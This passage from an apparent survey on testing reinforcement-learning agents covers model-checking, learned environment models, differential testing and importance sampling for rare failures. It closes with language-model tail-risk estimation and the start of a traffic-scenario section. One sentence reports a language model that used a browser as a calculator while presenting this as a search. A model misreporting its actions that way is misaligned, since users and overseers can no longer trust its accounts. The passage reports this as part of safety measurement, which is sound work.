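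The first agent had always started from the same place during training. The method needed 33 queries over five rounds to determine that 145 of the 196 states were safe and the other 51 were failing. When the researchers kept the estimates but chose the queries at random, they had to query nearly all the states on average. The second agent had trained from random starting states, and one round was enough to prove it safe in every state where safety was possible. This suggests that varied training starts helped.

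The number of failing states, 51, is not the number of wrong decisions, because one wrong decision can make every state that leads to it fail. A state also counts as failing if no policy is guaranteed to avoid the lava from there.

A second grid, modelled on part of Barcelona, tested performance. The agent had to drive to the Sagrada Família within 100 steps without going the wrong way down a one-way street. The method found several crossings where one agent took a wrong turn and proved that another agent was optimal in all 426 states. Random testing found only about 13 failing starts with 2,000 queries, but that is a high yield if each test ran for all 100 steps, because the budget would then have covered only 20 tests.

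### A drone in the wind

In the third task, which had 25,517 states, a drone had to reach a target without hitting a building or leaving the area. The threshold was a 95% probability of avoiding both. The controllers came from *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023), which computed them from a model, with safety as an explicit aim, rather than by reinforcement learning. Pranger and colleagues tested one controller for each of five wind settings. In the table, an avoidable unsafe state is one where the controller missed the threshold but another policy would have met it.

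| Wind noise | Avoidable unsafe states | Time with ranking | Time with random queries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 270 s | 1,793 s | 6.6 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 320 s | 2,227 s | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1,264 s | 2,570 s | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 1,383 s | 2,844 s | 2.1 |
| 1.0 | 775 | 2,422 s | 4,016 s | 1.7 |

Finding 15 states among 25,517 is impressive, especially in a controller designed to be safe. However, the time advantage was much smaller in strong wind, and smallest for the controller with the most faults.

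The researchers also ran random tests of up to three steps with a budget of 50,000 queries. On average, 613 tests failed at a noise level of 0.75, and 1,120 failed at 1.0. These counts are not comparable with the 15 and 775 in the table. Even if every test had used only one query, random starts would have landed in one of the 15 states only about 30 times. Nearly all of the 613 failures must therefore have started elsewhere, either in states where no policy could reach 95% or in states where the controller met the threshold but failed by chance. The researchers could distinguish these cases with the model, but not with random testing.

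### Skiing with clustered states

In the video game *Atari Skiing*, the player steers a skier between trees and poles. The model includes the skier's position, tilt and speed, and has about 2.2 million states. Querying all the important ones takes a long time, so Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states with a rank above 0.8 into clusters. They placed the agent in a random 20% of the states in each cluster and ran it for a number of steps. If any test failed, they marked the whole cluster as failing; otherwise, they marked it as safe.

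With clusters of 25 states on average, the method needed up to five times fewer tests. This was about the largest reduction possible, since the method tested a fifth of each cluster. Larger clusters reduced the number of tests less, because one failure caused more states to be marked as failing and the next rounds had to test the area around them. The total time fell only from 127 to 86 minutes, because testing the agent had taken 36 of the 127 minutes.

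Clustering also removes the guarantee. In a cluster of 25 states with one unsafe state, five tests miss that state 80% of the time. If three states are unsafe, five tests miss all three about half the time. The method then treats the whole cluster as safe, and this error can spread to the states that lead into the cluster. The method can also mark safe states as unsafe, because a single failing test makes the whole cluster count as unsafe.

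The tested agent collided only when it started too close to an obstacle. This is reassuring, but as with the Mario tests, the share of failing states doesn't measure how often the agent would fail in normal play.

### Why not query every state?

The experiments leave out an obvious alternative, which is to query the policy in every state first, delete the actions it doesn't choose, and run the model checker once on what remains. With only one action left in each state, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, so the probability of staying safe from each state can be computed exactly.

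This would probably have been faster in the smaller tasks. In the gridworld, the 33 queries took 0.11 seconds, so all 196 would have taken less than a second, while the whole procedure took 12 seconds. In the drone task, the version with random queries probably ran about 50 rounds of 500 queries, at roughly 35 seconds per round. If so, a single round with all the answers might have taken less than a minute, compared with 270 seconds for the ranked version. Choosing queries carefully is worthwhile when queries are slow or limited, as they would be if the tester had to set up a physical robot or if a supplier restricted access to the policy.

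Another way to save queries is to consider only the states that the policy can reach. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) describes a tool that begins at one state, looks up the policy's action, adds every state that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. On the ice, the policy that always presses "up" never leaves the top row, so the tool would need only four queries.

Gross used it to check a neural network that orders blood platelets, which expire within about five days. The full model has 1,684,220 states, but only 5,209 were both reachable under the policy and relevant to a shortage. From the chosen starting state, the blood bank had a 2.9% probability of running out of platelets within 200 steps, or 100 days. Under the best possible policy, that probability would have been about 3 in 10 billion, so almost all of the risk was avoidable. However, a policy that only aims to avoid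 shortages might waste more platelets.

The exact model also showed that in about half of the shortages, the stock fell straight from at least five units to zero, which would give the staff no warning. Gross then replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6, which hardly changed the probabilities of a shortage and of a full store. Such a replacement measures how much a decision matters when the policy itself makes the later decisions, whereas the rank assumes that the later decisions are optimal.

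The platelet result is a failure rate for one starting state, so it would not cover a blood bank that began with an unusual stock. Importance-driven testing gives a verdict for every state, but the model checker must handle the whole MDP. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses a hospital model small enough for either approach, and recommends checking only the reachable states for models too large to check in full.

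### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee covers only the model, so small errors in the model's probabilities matter. Suppose a robot makes ten moves on slippery ground, and the model gives each move a 1% chance of an accident. The calculated probability of finishing without an accident is 90%. If the true risk is 3% per move, the actual probability is 74%.

The paper that introduced the drone task estimated the probabilities in a plain MDP from samples and used PRISM to calculate how often the drone would reach its target safely. In strong turbulence, the drone succeeded much less often than the calculated guarantee. The paper obtained reliable guarantees by giving each probability as a range and assuming the worst values within it. Importance-driven testing uses a single number for each probability, so it lacks this protection against errors in the model.

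The model must also divide the world into a finite number of states. In a continuous environment, one model state covers many slightly different positions and speeds, and a neural network may not choose the same action in all of them. Querying the network at one of these points therefore reveals little about its actions at the others. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes tools that can prove which actions a network will choose throughout a region of inputs. Importance-driven testing could use these tools to check a whole model state instead of a single point in it, but exact proofs can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

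The policy must be deterministic because one query reveals one action. If a policy in the small example went right one time in ten, a single query in s1 would probably return "left", and the method would then wrongly count both states as proven safe. The policy must also base its action only on the current state, because an agent with memory could go left on its first visit to a state and right on its second.

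Even with an accurate model, the model checker's results can be wrong, because value iteration usually stops when the values barely change between updates. Suppose a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of falling at each step and keeps moving indefinitely. It is certain to fall eventually, but the first update raises the calculated probability from 0 to only 0.000001. A program that stops at changes below 0.00001 would report almost no risk.

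*Certificates for Probabilistic Pushdown Automata via Optimistic Value Iteration* (2023) calls such stopping rules formally unsound, and *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) notes that they have caused errors in practical benchmarks. One remedy is to calculate a lower and an upper bound and stop only when they are close. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) describes several ways to do this. Pranger and colleagues also use value iteration, so their proofs for the gridworld and the drone, which had no time limit, depend on the stopping rule. The Skiing calculation ended after a fixed 200 steps, so it does not have this problem.

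### Ranking decisions without a model

The idea that some decisions matter more than others came from an earlier paper that Chockler also co-wrote, *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020). Its method needs no model. It runs the policy many times with small changes to its decisions, then ranks states with a statistical technique that programmers use to locate bugs. To check the ranking, the researchers kept the policy's choices only in the highest-ranked states and used a default action everywhere else. These simplified policies performed about as well as the originals. The method also handled larger Atari games, but a ranking based on sample runs can't prove that any state is safe.

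Betten and colleagues later found another way to select decisive tests without a model. They run several trained policies on each test and score it by the share that fail, or 0 if they all fail. For example, a test that four of five policies fail scores 0.8. Such a test is hard but solvable, and the different outcomes show that the policy's decisions affect the result. However, the score depends on the policies available. If all five share a weakness, the method discards the tests that would reveal it.

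No direct extension of importance-driven testing seems to have appeared by October 2026. Tappler has since worked on a different approach. *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning*, a March talk by Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci (2026), proposes learning readable rules from an agent's behaviour, such as "go south if there is food to the south". The approach then generalises each rule, here to the east and west, to look for weaknesses in the policy.

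Pranger and colleagues had planned to adapt their method to stochastic policies and to learn the environment model during training. The need for a model remains a major obstacle across the field. Marzari and colleagues report that most verification methods still assume the environment's dynamics are known or accurately approximated. They also report that methods covering whole episodes scale poorly and have no standard benchmarks.

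## Learned environment models: model-based testing without a given model

Importance-driven testing needs a model of the environment, but most testers have only a simulator and recorded episodes. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) presents CASTLE, a method that turns such recordings into an MDP with a few hundred or a thousand states. CASTLE needs no equations for the environment, but the agent must choose from a short list of actions.

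### From recorded episodes to a finite model

In a continuous environment, the same state practically never occurs twice. The recordings for CASTLE's four test tasks contained between 210,000 and 560,000 steps, each with a different state. A model with one state per step would only repeat the recordings, so CASTLE groups similar states first:

1. Record 2,500 episodes of a trained agent.
2. If a state consists of many numbers, reduce it to a few.
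3. Sort the reduced states into k clusters with k-means, which places k centres and assigns each state to the nearest one.
4. Rewrite each episode as a sequence of cluster numbers and actions, with labels for the start, the goal and failure.
5. Learn an MDP from these sequences.

After step 4, a Mountain Car episode might read "start, left, 1, right, 1, …, right, 15 and goal".

For step 2, Tappler and colleagues keep the information that best predicts the agent's action. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) does this automatically by finding the combinations of numbers that best separate states in which the agent acted differently. A Lunar Lander state has eight numbers, which LDA can reduce to at most three combinations because there are four actions. The alternative is to choose features by hand, which took a few hours, and use decision trees to check that they still predict the actions.

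This criterion makes sense for copying an agent, but it is risky for testing one. Suppose an agent crashes a lander because it ignores the lander's sideways speed. That speed then doesn't affect the agent's actions, so LDA may discard it, even though it is needed to explain the crashes.

### When two situations count as one state

Step 5 uses automata learning, which infers a finite-state model from observed behaviour. The IOALERGIA algorithm first arranges the sequences in a tree. Episodes that begin identically share a branch, and each branch has a count of the episodes that followed it. The algorithm then merges nodes that have the same label and similar futures, which turns the tree into a compact model with loops.

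The usual test for similar futures in this family of algorithms is a Hoeffding bound. Suppose an action led to a certain outcome f₁ times out of n₁ from one node and f₂ times out of n₂ from another. The two nodes pass if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂) · √(½ ln(2/ε)).

The algorithm checks every action and outcome, then repeats this for the nodes that follow. Tappler and colleagues set ε to 0.005, which makes the last factor 1.73.

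Suppose cluster 7 contains landers just above the ground. Node A follows a slow descent and node B a fast one. With the engines off, 30 of 40 landers from A landed safely, but only 3 of 10 from B. The difference is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45, which is below the limit of (0.158 + 0.316) × 1.73 = 0.82, so the nodes pass. If their other futures also match, the algorithm merges them into one state with a 66% chance of landing safely (33 of 50), more than twice the rate recorded for the fast descent.

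With ten times as many episodes and the same proportions, the limit would fall to 0.26 and the nodes would stay separate. The test therefore merges nodes by default when data are scarce. Two nodes with 11 visits each always pass the test, even if one always leads to a landing and the other always to a crash. Rare failures require even more data. To separate a state that leads to a crash 1% of the time from one that never does, the test would need about 120,000 visits to each.

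### Refining the model with new episodes

The first model describes only what the recorded agent did. CASTLE uses the model checker PRISM to compute the policy most likely to reach the goal in the model. It then runs this policy for 50 episodes in the real simulator, adds the episodes to the data and learns a new model. In the experiments, it repeated this 25 times, or 15 times in Cart Pole.

While the policy runs, CASTLE must match the simulator's current state to a model state. An early model may lack a transition to the cluster the simulator has just entered. CASTLE therefore tracks up to four candidate states, gives more weight to those whose cluster centres are close to the simulator's state, and draws an action according to these weights.

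The table shows the results, averaged over five runs. In Acrobot, the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum up to a target height.

| Task | Reduction | Clusters | Model states | Mean reward | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | by hand | 256 | 472 | −113 | 42% |
| Acrobot | LDA | 256 | 482 | −156 | 4% |
| Lunar Lander | by hand | 1,024 | 1,122 | 213 | 81% |
| Lunar Lander | LDA | 1,024 | 1,100 | 103 | 35% |
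| Mountain Car | none | 256 | 363 | −136 | 42% |
| Cart Pole | none | 128 | 213 | 195 | 88% |

The preprint gives 512 clusters for Lunar Lander, but Muškardin's doctoral thesis, *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (2024), gives 1,024. The second figure is more likely to be right because one of the clusters in his later tests is numbered 970. If it is right, the model has barely more states than clusters, and automata learning added little to the clustering in this task.

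The goal in Acrobot was to reach the height within 100 steps. With a limit of 130 steps, the success rates rose to 82% and 35%. In Lunar Lander, the policy from the hand-made reduction earned more reward than two of the three trained agents, and the landers that failed to touch down hovered near the target instead of crashing.

The 42% for Mountain Car can't be the share of episodes in which the car reached the top. A timeout scores −200, so if 58% of episodes had timed out, the rest would have had to average about 48 steps to give a mean of −136, but the trained agent needed about 110.

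Tappler and colleagues say CASTLE needs an amount of data comparable to reinforcement learning. In Mountain Car, CASTLE used about 490,000 steps, while training the agent took a million. But most of CASTLE's steps were recorded from that trained agent, so the total should also include the agent's training steps. This hardly matters in testing, where the trained agent already exists.

A policy that works is only indirect evidence that the model is accurate, because the model checker can choose the best action as long as the model ranks the actions correctly. If the true chances of success for two actions are 90% and 60%, a model with 50% and 40% still leads to the correct choice. The experiments do not compare the model's probabilities with the frequencies in the simulator, although a failure rate calculated from the model would depend on how closely they match.

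### Steering two agents into the same situation

The peer-reviewed version, *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2024), adds an application to testing, which Muškardin's thesis describes in detail. The tester uses the learned model only to reach an interesting situation, then hands control to the agent under test in the real simulator.

Differential testing normally means giving two programs the same input and comparing their outputs. Here it means comparing how often two agents fail from the same cluster. As with the second policy in Kang and colleagues' comparison, if one agent fails much less often, at least some of the other's failures were avoidable.

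The tester first ranks the clusters with the value estimates Q(s, a) of one agent. The importance of cluster k is

I(k) = Σ [maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)],

summed over all the states in k that the agent visited in 1,000 episodes. A cluster scores high if the choice of action matters there, if the agent visits it often, or both. For each of the ten highest-ranked clusters, the test proceeds as follows:

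1. Refine the model with the cluster as the goal, for at most six rounds of 100 episodes, and compute a steering policy.
2. Steer until the simulator enters the cluster. If the episode ends first, the run is inconclusive.
3. Hand over to one of the two agents until the episode ends, and record a pass or a failure.
4. Repeat with the other agent, and keep alternating.
5. Stop when Fisher's exact test shows a significant difference, or after 8,000 runs.

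Fisher's test holds the total number of failures fixed and calculates how often chance alone would split them at least as unevenly as observed. Suppose each agent has had 20 runs, and one failed 9 times and the other twice. If the agents were equally safe, 11 failures would split at least this unevenly 3.1% of the time, which is below the 5% limit. With 8 failures against 2, the figure would be 6.5%, and testing would continue.

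Muškardin compared agents trained with DQN and PPO. In Lunar Lander, their mean rewards were almost equal, at 280 and 283, but the PPO agent failed significantly more often in eight of the ten clusters. In Cart Pole, both agents had a perfect score of 200, but the DQN agent failed significantly more often in six clusters. Agents that perform similarly in ordinary episodes can therefore fail at quite different rates when put in difficult situations.

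The statistical significance of each single cluster is doubtful because the tester checks after every run and stops at the first significant result. Each check is another chance for two equally safe agents to look different. With ten evenly spaced checks, the usual 5% risk of a false alarm rises to about 19%, and this procedure allows thousands of checks. Stopping at a significant result also tends to exaggerate the difference. Fixing the number of runs in advance would solve both problems.

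The pattern across clusters is better evidence. False alarms should point to either agent about equally often, so if all the results were false alarms, the eight Lunar Lander results would all point to the same agent less than 1% of the time, and the six Cart Pole results about 3% of the time.

Muškardin checked that both agents also visit all the tested clusters in their own episodes. But a cluster covers a range of states, and the steering policy may enter it faster or at a different angle than either agent would. The comparison is fair because both agents take over from the same steering policy, but as in the Mario study, the results don't measure how often the agents fail in normal use. The DQN agent's value estimates also determined which clusters counted as important. Muškardin points out that this agent did better in one task and worse in the other, so using its estimates did not obviously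 favour it.

If the simulator can load a saved state, as Betten and colleagues require, the tester could start both agents directly in the cluster and would need no steering model. Steering is most useful when the tester can only reset the environment to its normal start. It also avoids the main weakness of the replayed action lists in the Mario study, because the steering policy can react when a step turns out differently than expected.

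*Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL* (Tappler and Lorber, 2024) returned to Super Mario with a learned MDP and compared several ways of selecting tests from it. Selecting tests intelligently exposed more failures but did not necessarily activate more of the network's neurons. This result is a reason not to rely on neuron activation, a popular measure of how thorough a set of tests is.

### What remains of a safety claim

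In the differential tests, an error in the model wastes runs or leaves a cluster unreached, but it cannot turn a pass into a failure, because the simulator determines the outcome. A model error can change the verdict when the tester calculates it from the model itself, for example by using a learned MDP in importance-driven testing. A shield is a program that blocks actions a model rates as too dangerous, so any error in the model directly affects which actions the agent may take. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) builds shields from learned MDPs to protect agents during training.

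Sampling error comes from estimating probabilities from a limited number of observations. If the recordings contain 200 examples of a move and no accident, the model's estimate of the risk is zero, but by the 3/n rule the true risk could be as high as 1.5%. More recordings of the move reduce this error. Until more are available, the tester can use probability ranges, as in the paper that introduced the drone task. Muškardin describes a method by Suilen and colleagues that learns such ranges from data.

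Abstraction error comes from treating different states as one. Suppose a cluster contains slow landers that crash 1% of the time and fast ones that crash 40% of the time, and 90% of the recorded landers were slow. With more recordings, the estimated crash probability settles at 4.9%, which is wrong for both groups. If the agent under test is fast in 80% of its arrivals in this cluster, it will crash from there about 32% of the time. A narrow range around 4.9% would make the estimate look reliable despite this error.

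More data can help indirectly by giving the merging test enough evidence to keep slow and fast descents apart, but only if they passed through different clusters or involved different actions beforehand. Otherwise the tester needs more clusters, which leaves fewer observations in each and increases the sampling error. In Mountain Car and Cart Pole, more clusters led to better policies, although learning the model took longer. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker instead construct a formal abstraction of the controller's behavior. Such a guarantee has to account for every state in a group, which requires knowledge of the environment's dynamics that recordings alone can't provide.

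The third problem is missing data. An action that was never taken in a state does not exist in the learned model, so even the model checker's worst policy never takes it. If the recorded robot on the ice always chose "left" in the square below the start, the model would contain no other action there, and the pessimistic estimate would leave out every action that can put the robot in the hole. Entire regions of the state space can be missing too. K-means assigns every state to its nearest centre, however far away, so a state unlike anything in the recordings would get the probabilities of some familiar cluster.

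More episodes of the same agent hardly reduce this problem, especially if the agent is good and rarely gets into trouble. CASTLE's refinement adds new behaviour, but its policies are designed to reach the goal, so most of the new data shows ways to succeed. A tester interested in safety could refine the model towards failures instead. A large distance to the nearest cluster centre would also be an easily computed warning that a state lies outside the data.

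*Learning from the Test* (August 2026) presents Delta, a method that needs no model and uses only the transitions it observes while testing the agent. Delta looks for both crashes and needlessly poor performance, and uses CureFuzz to find the crashes. It assumes that both the agent and the environment are deterministic, so one observation of a transition is enough and there is no sampling error. This assumption also rules out environments like the slippery ice.

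## Failure rates of nearly reliable agents: driving and humanoid control

A tester who has no reliable model of the environment can still measure a failure rate by running random episodes, but a nearly reliable agent rarely fails in them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even a random test of 300,000 episodes, more than it had trained for, would have had a 6.5% chance of including no falls.

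The DeepMind team used earlier, weaker versions of the agent to learn which starting conditions are dangerous, which helped them find a first failure quickly and then estimate how often the agent fails. Their method for finding failures is the "sampling" method that Biagiola and Tonella later compared with Indago.

### Learning from weaker agents

The failure predictor f(x) is a network that estimates the probability that the agent fails from start x. Like Indago's classifier, it learns from the training log. Episodes from the final humanoid would be of little use, since collecting 100 falls would take about 11 million episodes.

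Each logged example includes the start, the outcome, how far training had progressed and, where it varied, how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions. This lets the network learn that a start that made an early, noisy version of the agent fail is less dangerous for a later one. Uesato and colleagues left out early training, when the agent failed very often, and kept the last 150,000 episodes for driving and 200,000 for the humanoid.

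They explain the benefit with a simple case. Suppose the probability of failure is g(x) · h(v), where g(x) describes how hard start x is and h(v) describes how error-prone version v of the agent is. A version that fails 100 times as often provides 100 times as many failures for learning g. h is still hard to learn for the final agent, but an error in it multiplies every prediction by the same factor, so the ranking of starts doesn't change.

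### The first failure

In Driving, twelve numbers describe a race track, and a failure is any collision with a wall. In Humanoid, the robot must stay standing, and it fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. Its starting poses came from successful episodes of another trained agent, so staying upright was possible from each one.

To find a failure, the tester draws 1,000 random starts in Driving or 10,000 in Humanoid, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails. The tester draws new starts each time in case the predictor has overrated the danger of the top one. If the predictor were perfect, the fastest approach would be to keep rerunning the single most dangerous start.

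The table gives the expected number of episodes up to the first failure, as the median of five agents with the range in brackets.

| Task | Random testing | Failure predictor | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) | 3,100 times |

Training the predictor reduces the search's time advantage over random testing. In Humanoid, random testing took 77 hours on average, while training the predictor took 70 minutes and the search took 6 minutes, so training and search together were 61 times faster. In Driving, they were 27 times faster.

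These gains are much larger than in Biagiola and Tonella's experiments, where the same search found at most about 13 times as many failures as random testing. One reason is that their agents failed more often. If 1% of random tests fail, no method can find failures more than 100 times as fast. For the humanoid, that limit was 110,000 times. Even after the 3,100-fold gain, only about 3% of the selected tests made it fall. The DeepMind logs were also far longer than Indago's.

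Scoring more candidates per test lowered the median for Humanoid further, from 33 episodes with 10,000 candidates to 11 with 100,000. With only 1,000 candidates, the median was 173. The highest predictions therefore did correspond to real danger in this task.

### Weighting each failure

The search does not estimate the failure rate, so Uesato and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws dangerous starting conditions more often and gives the resulting failures less weight to compensate.

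Let P(x) be the probability of start x in normal use, Q(x) the probability with which the tester draws it, and f\*(x) the agent's true probability of failing from it. The failure rate is

p = Σ P(x) f\*(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · f\*(x).

The second sum only multiplies and divides by Q(x), which is allowed as long as Q(x) is above zero wherever the agent can fail. It is the average result of tests drawn from Q if each failure counts P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. With n tests, the estimate is therefore

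p̂ = (1/n) Σ wₜcₜ, where wₜ = P(xₜ)/Q(xₜ),

and cₜ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals p.

Suppose 0.1% of a car's drives are in dense fog, and the agent crashes in 10% of those drives and in no others. Its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester runs 1,000 drives, 500 in fog and 500 in other conditions. About 50 end in a crash, and each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate.

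With 1,000 random drives, the tester would expect 0.1 crashes and would usually see none. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 13%, and random testing would need about 550,000 drives to match that.

### How often to draw each start

The best choice of Q is less obvious than it seems. The variance of a single weighted result is

Σ P(x)² f\*(x)/Q(x) − p².

Random testing uses Q = P, which gives a variance of p − p². Scaling each start's probability by its chance of failure, so that Q(x) = P(x)f\*(x)/p, gives the same variance if every start has a nonzero chance of failure. The tester sees more failures, but the occasional failure from a nearly safe start gets a very large weight, which cancels the benefit.

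Uesato and colleagues show that the variance is lowest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f\*(x). If two starts are equally common and one fails 100 times as often as the other, the tester should draw it ten times as often. Since the true f\* is unknown, they put the prediction f in its place:

1. Draw a random start x.
2. Accept it with probability √f(x), and otherwise draw again.
3. Run the agent from the accepted start. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
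4. After T runs, divide the total by T and multiply it by the average of √f over a large number of random starts.

The last step uses only predictions, so it needs no simulator runs. Suppose the average of √f is 0.02. A start with a prediction of 0.04 has a 20% chance of acceptance, and a failure from it has a weight of 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. A start with a prediction of 0.0001 has a 1% chance, and a failure from it has a weight of 0.02/0.01 = 2. Doubling every prediction would multiply the average and each start's √f by the same factor, so the estimate would not change.

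The researchers ran the procedure many times to find how many episodes it needed to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three 95% of the time. In Driving, it needed 750 episodes, while random testing needed 11,000. In Humanoid, it needed 15,000, compared with 510,000 for random testing. At the speed of the random search above, the Humanoid saving cuts simulator time from about 15 days to under 11 hours.

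The gains of 14 and 34 times in estimating the failure rate are much smaller than the gains in finding the first failure, because an estimate has to include every kind of failure in its proper proportion, while a search can concentrate on the worst starting condition among thousands.

Such estimates can also help a developer choose between versions of an agent. Of 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training, 36 never fell in the random tests, so those tests gave no basis for choosing between them. Selecting by the predictor-based estimates yielded a version more than three times as reliable, as measured separately with 160,000 random episodes per version. Reliability had not risen steadily during training, so the last version would have been a poor choice.

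### Do weak and strong agents fail in the same places?

The method assumes that earlier versions fail in ways related to the final agent's failures, though not necessarily from exactly the same starts. *DreamTest* reran logged failures in other tasks and found that many had become passes, and one of the five DeepMind humanoids passed every test it had failed in training. The predictor still found new failures for that humanoid quickly, so the dangerous regions remained even though the individual failures had disappeared.

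Training can also remove a whole region of failures. An early driving agent might crash on sharp bends because it steers badly. The final agent might steer well but drive much faster and crash at the end of long straights, where the slower early agent had no trouble. The predictor would then select tests on bends that are now safe. Uesato and colleagues trained their driving agent on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks, which cut its failure rate roughly 20-fold, and such training could easily change where the remaining failures are.

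They argue that their estimates show good coverage, because the variance would become very large if the sampler neglected some kind of failure. The better evidence is the comparison with failure rates measured over 5 million random episodes in Driving and 20 million in Humanoid. But a sampler that missed half of all failures would produce estimates around half the true rate, which still counts as a success when the tolerance is a factor of three. The predictor also beat random testing at stricter tolerances, so the sampler is unlikely to have missed that many failures here. A tester with a new agent would have no measured failure rate to check against.

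They also reassure readers that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the danger. A uniform overestimate cancels out, so this helps only if the predictor overestimates the danger of safe-looking starts more than that of the others. The design of the humanoid predictor is a more useful protection. It compares each start with the 32 most similar ones in the log, and if none is close, its prediction moves towards 50%. The tests therefore include unfamiliar starts often instead of almost never.

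### When the sampler misses a failing region

If the sampler gives a failing region almost no probability, the estimated failure rate is usually too low, and the results give no sign of the error. Suppose crosswinds follow a normal distribution, and a car crashes if the wind from the left exceeds 4 standard deviations or the wind from the right exceeds 3. The failure rate is about 1 in 720. The tester knows only about the crashes caused by wind from the left, and centres the sampler on a left wind of 4 standard deviations.

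The estimate then settles at about 1 in 32,000, which is 44 times too low. The sampler would produce a dangerous wind from the right only about once in 800 billion tests. That failure's weight, at least about 500 million, would correct the average over endless repetitions, but no tester will ever see it. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that in such cases the estimate closely matches the rate for the known region alone, while the error calculated from the data can look acceptable.

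*Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) recommends always drawing some of the tests from the natural distribution. If their share is ε, no importance weight can exceed 1/ε. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this approach for language models that rarely make mistakes, and *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses it for a four-legged robot that fails 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes. At that rate, 50 random trials would have a 2% chance of containing a failure.

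Limiting the weights doesn't find the missing failures, however. In the fog example, 500 of the 1,000 drives already take place in other conditions, and no weight exceeds 2. Suppose the agent also crashes once in 10,000 of those other drives, which doubles its true failure rate to 2 in 10,000. There is a 95% chance that the 500 drives include no such crash. The estimate is then still about 1 in 10,000, and the standard error is still 13%, which gives no sign that failures were missed. In the remaining 5% of cases, a single crash raises the estimate to about 21 in 10,000. The method is unbiased because these estimates average out to the true rate, but neither is close to it.

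By the 3/n rule, 500 drives without a crash show only that the agent fails in fewer than 0.6% of drives outside fog. Importance sampling does not reduce the number of random drives needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 there. The weighted estimate is therefore precise for the known danger but provides almost no information about unknown ones.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may be too low when the predictor is wrong, but argue that random testing with a practical number of episodes would often find no failures. They suggest running both methods in parallel and using the random estimate if random testing finds several failures. This takes at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone.

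Arief and colleagues instead estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. They train a classifier that never labels a failing case as safe, then estimate the probability of all the cases it labels as failing. A poor classifier makes the limit too high, but not too low. The guarantee requires danger to grow in one direction, so that every case more extreme than a failing one also fails. The crosswind example doesn't meet this condition because winds from both sides are dangerous.

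### Language models: weakened copies and replayed conversations

Weaker versions can also serve as the sampler. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered the internal activations of language models to make harmful answers more common. They collected answers from the altered model and weighted each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, both of which can be calculated exactly. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns that a sample of practical size can still miss failures that the altered model seldom writes.

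*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which takes real ChatGPT conversations without favouring difficult cases, has a new model write the next answer, and counts 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The real conversations approximate the natural distribution of inputs, whereas in the DeepMind experiments the simulators defined the natural distribution of starts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, the predictions were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates. The largest error was a factor of 21, for using the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers but the actual rate was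 35.2, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

Deployment Simulation has the same limits as any random test when failures are rare. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and describes it as a complement to deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could use importance sampling, drawing risky conversations more often and correcting for the bias. They add that even this would not be enough for failures that arise from new abilities that old conversations rarely call for.

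## Critical traffic scenarios for automated driving

In Uesato and colleagues' driving task, the only obstacles were the walls of the track, so the tester could specify the whole test before the car moved. On a public road, much of the danger comes from what other drivers do during the drive, so the tester has to choose those drivers' behaviour step by step. This is a sequential decision problem, and several groups solve it with reinforcement learning. In most of the studies below, the trained agent is therefore the adversary, not the system under test.

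### From a traffic situation to a test

A traffic scenario specifies a road, the starting position and speed of every vehicle, and how the other vehicles behave over time. For example, the tested car drives at 25 metres per second in the right-hand lane of a straight road. A car on its left, travelling at 15 metres per second, moves into the right-hand lane 30 metres ahead of it.

The oracle can check for a collision, but a search also needs to know how close the successful runs came to one. A common measure is time to collision (TTC), the time until two vehicles touch if both keep their present speed and course:

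TTC = gap / closing speed.

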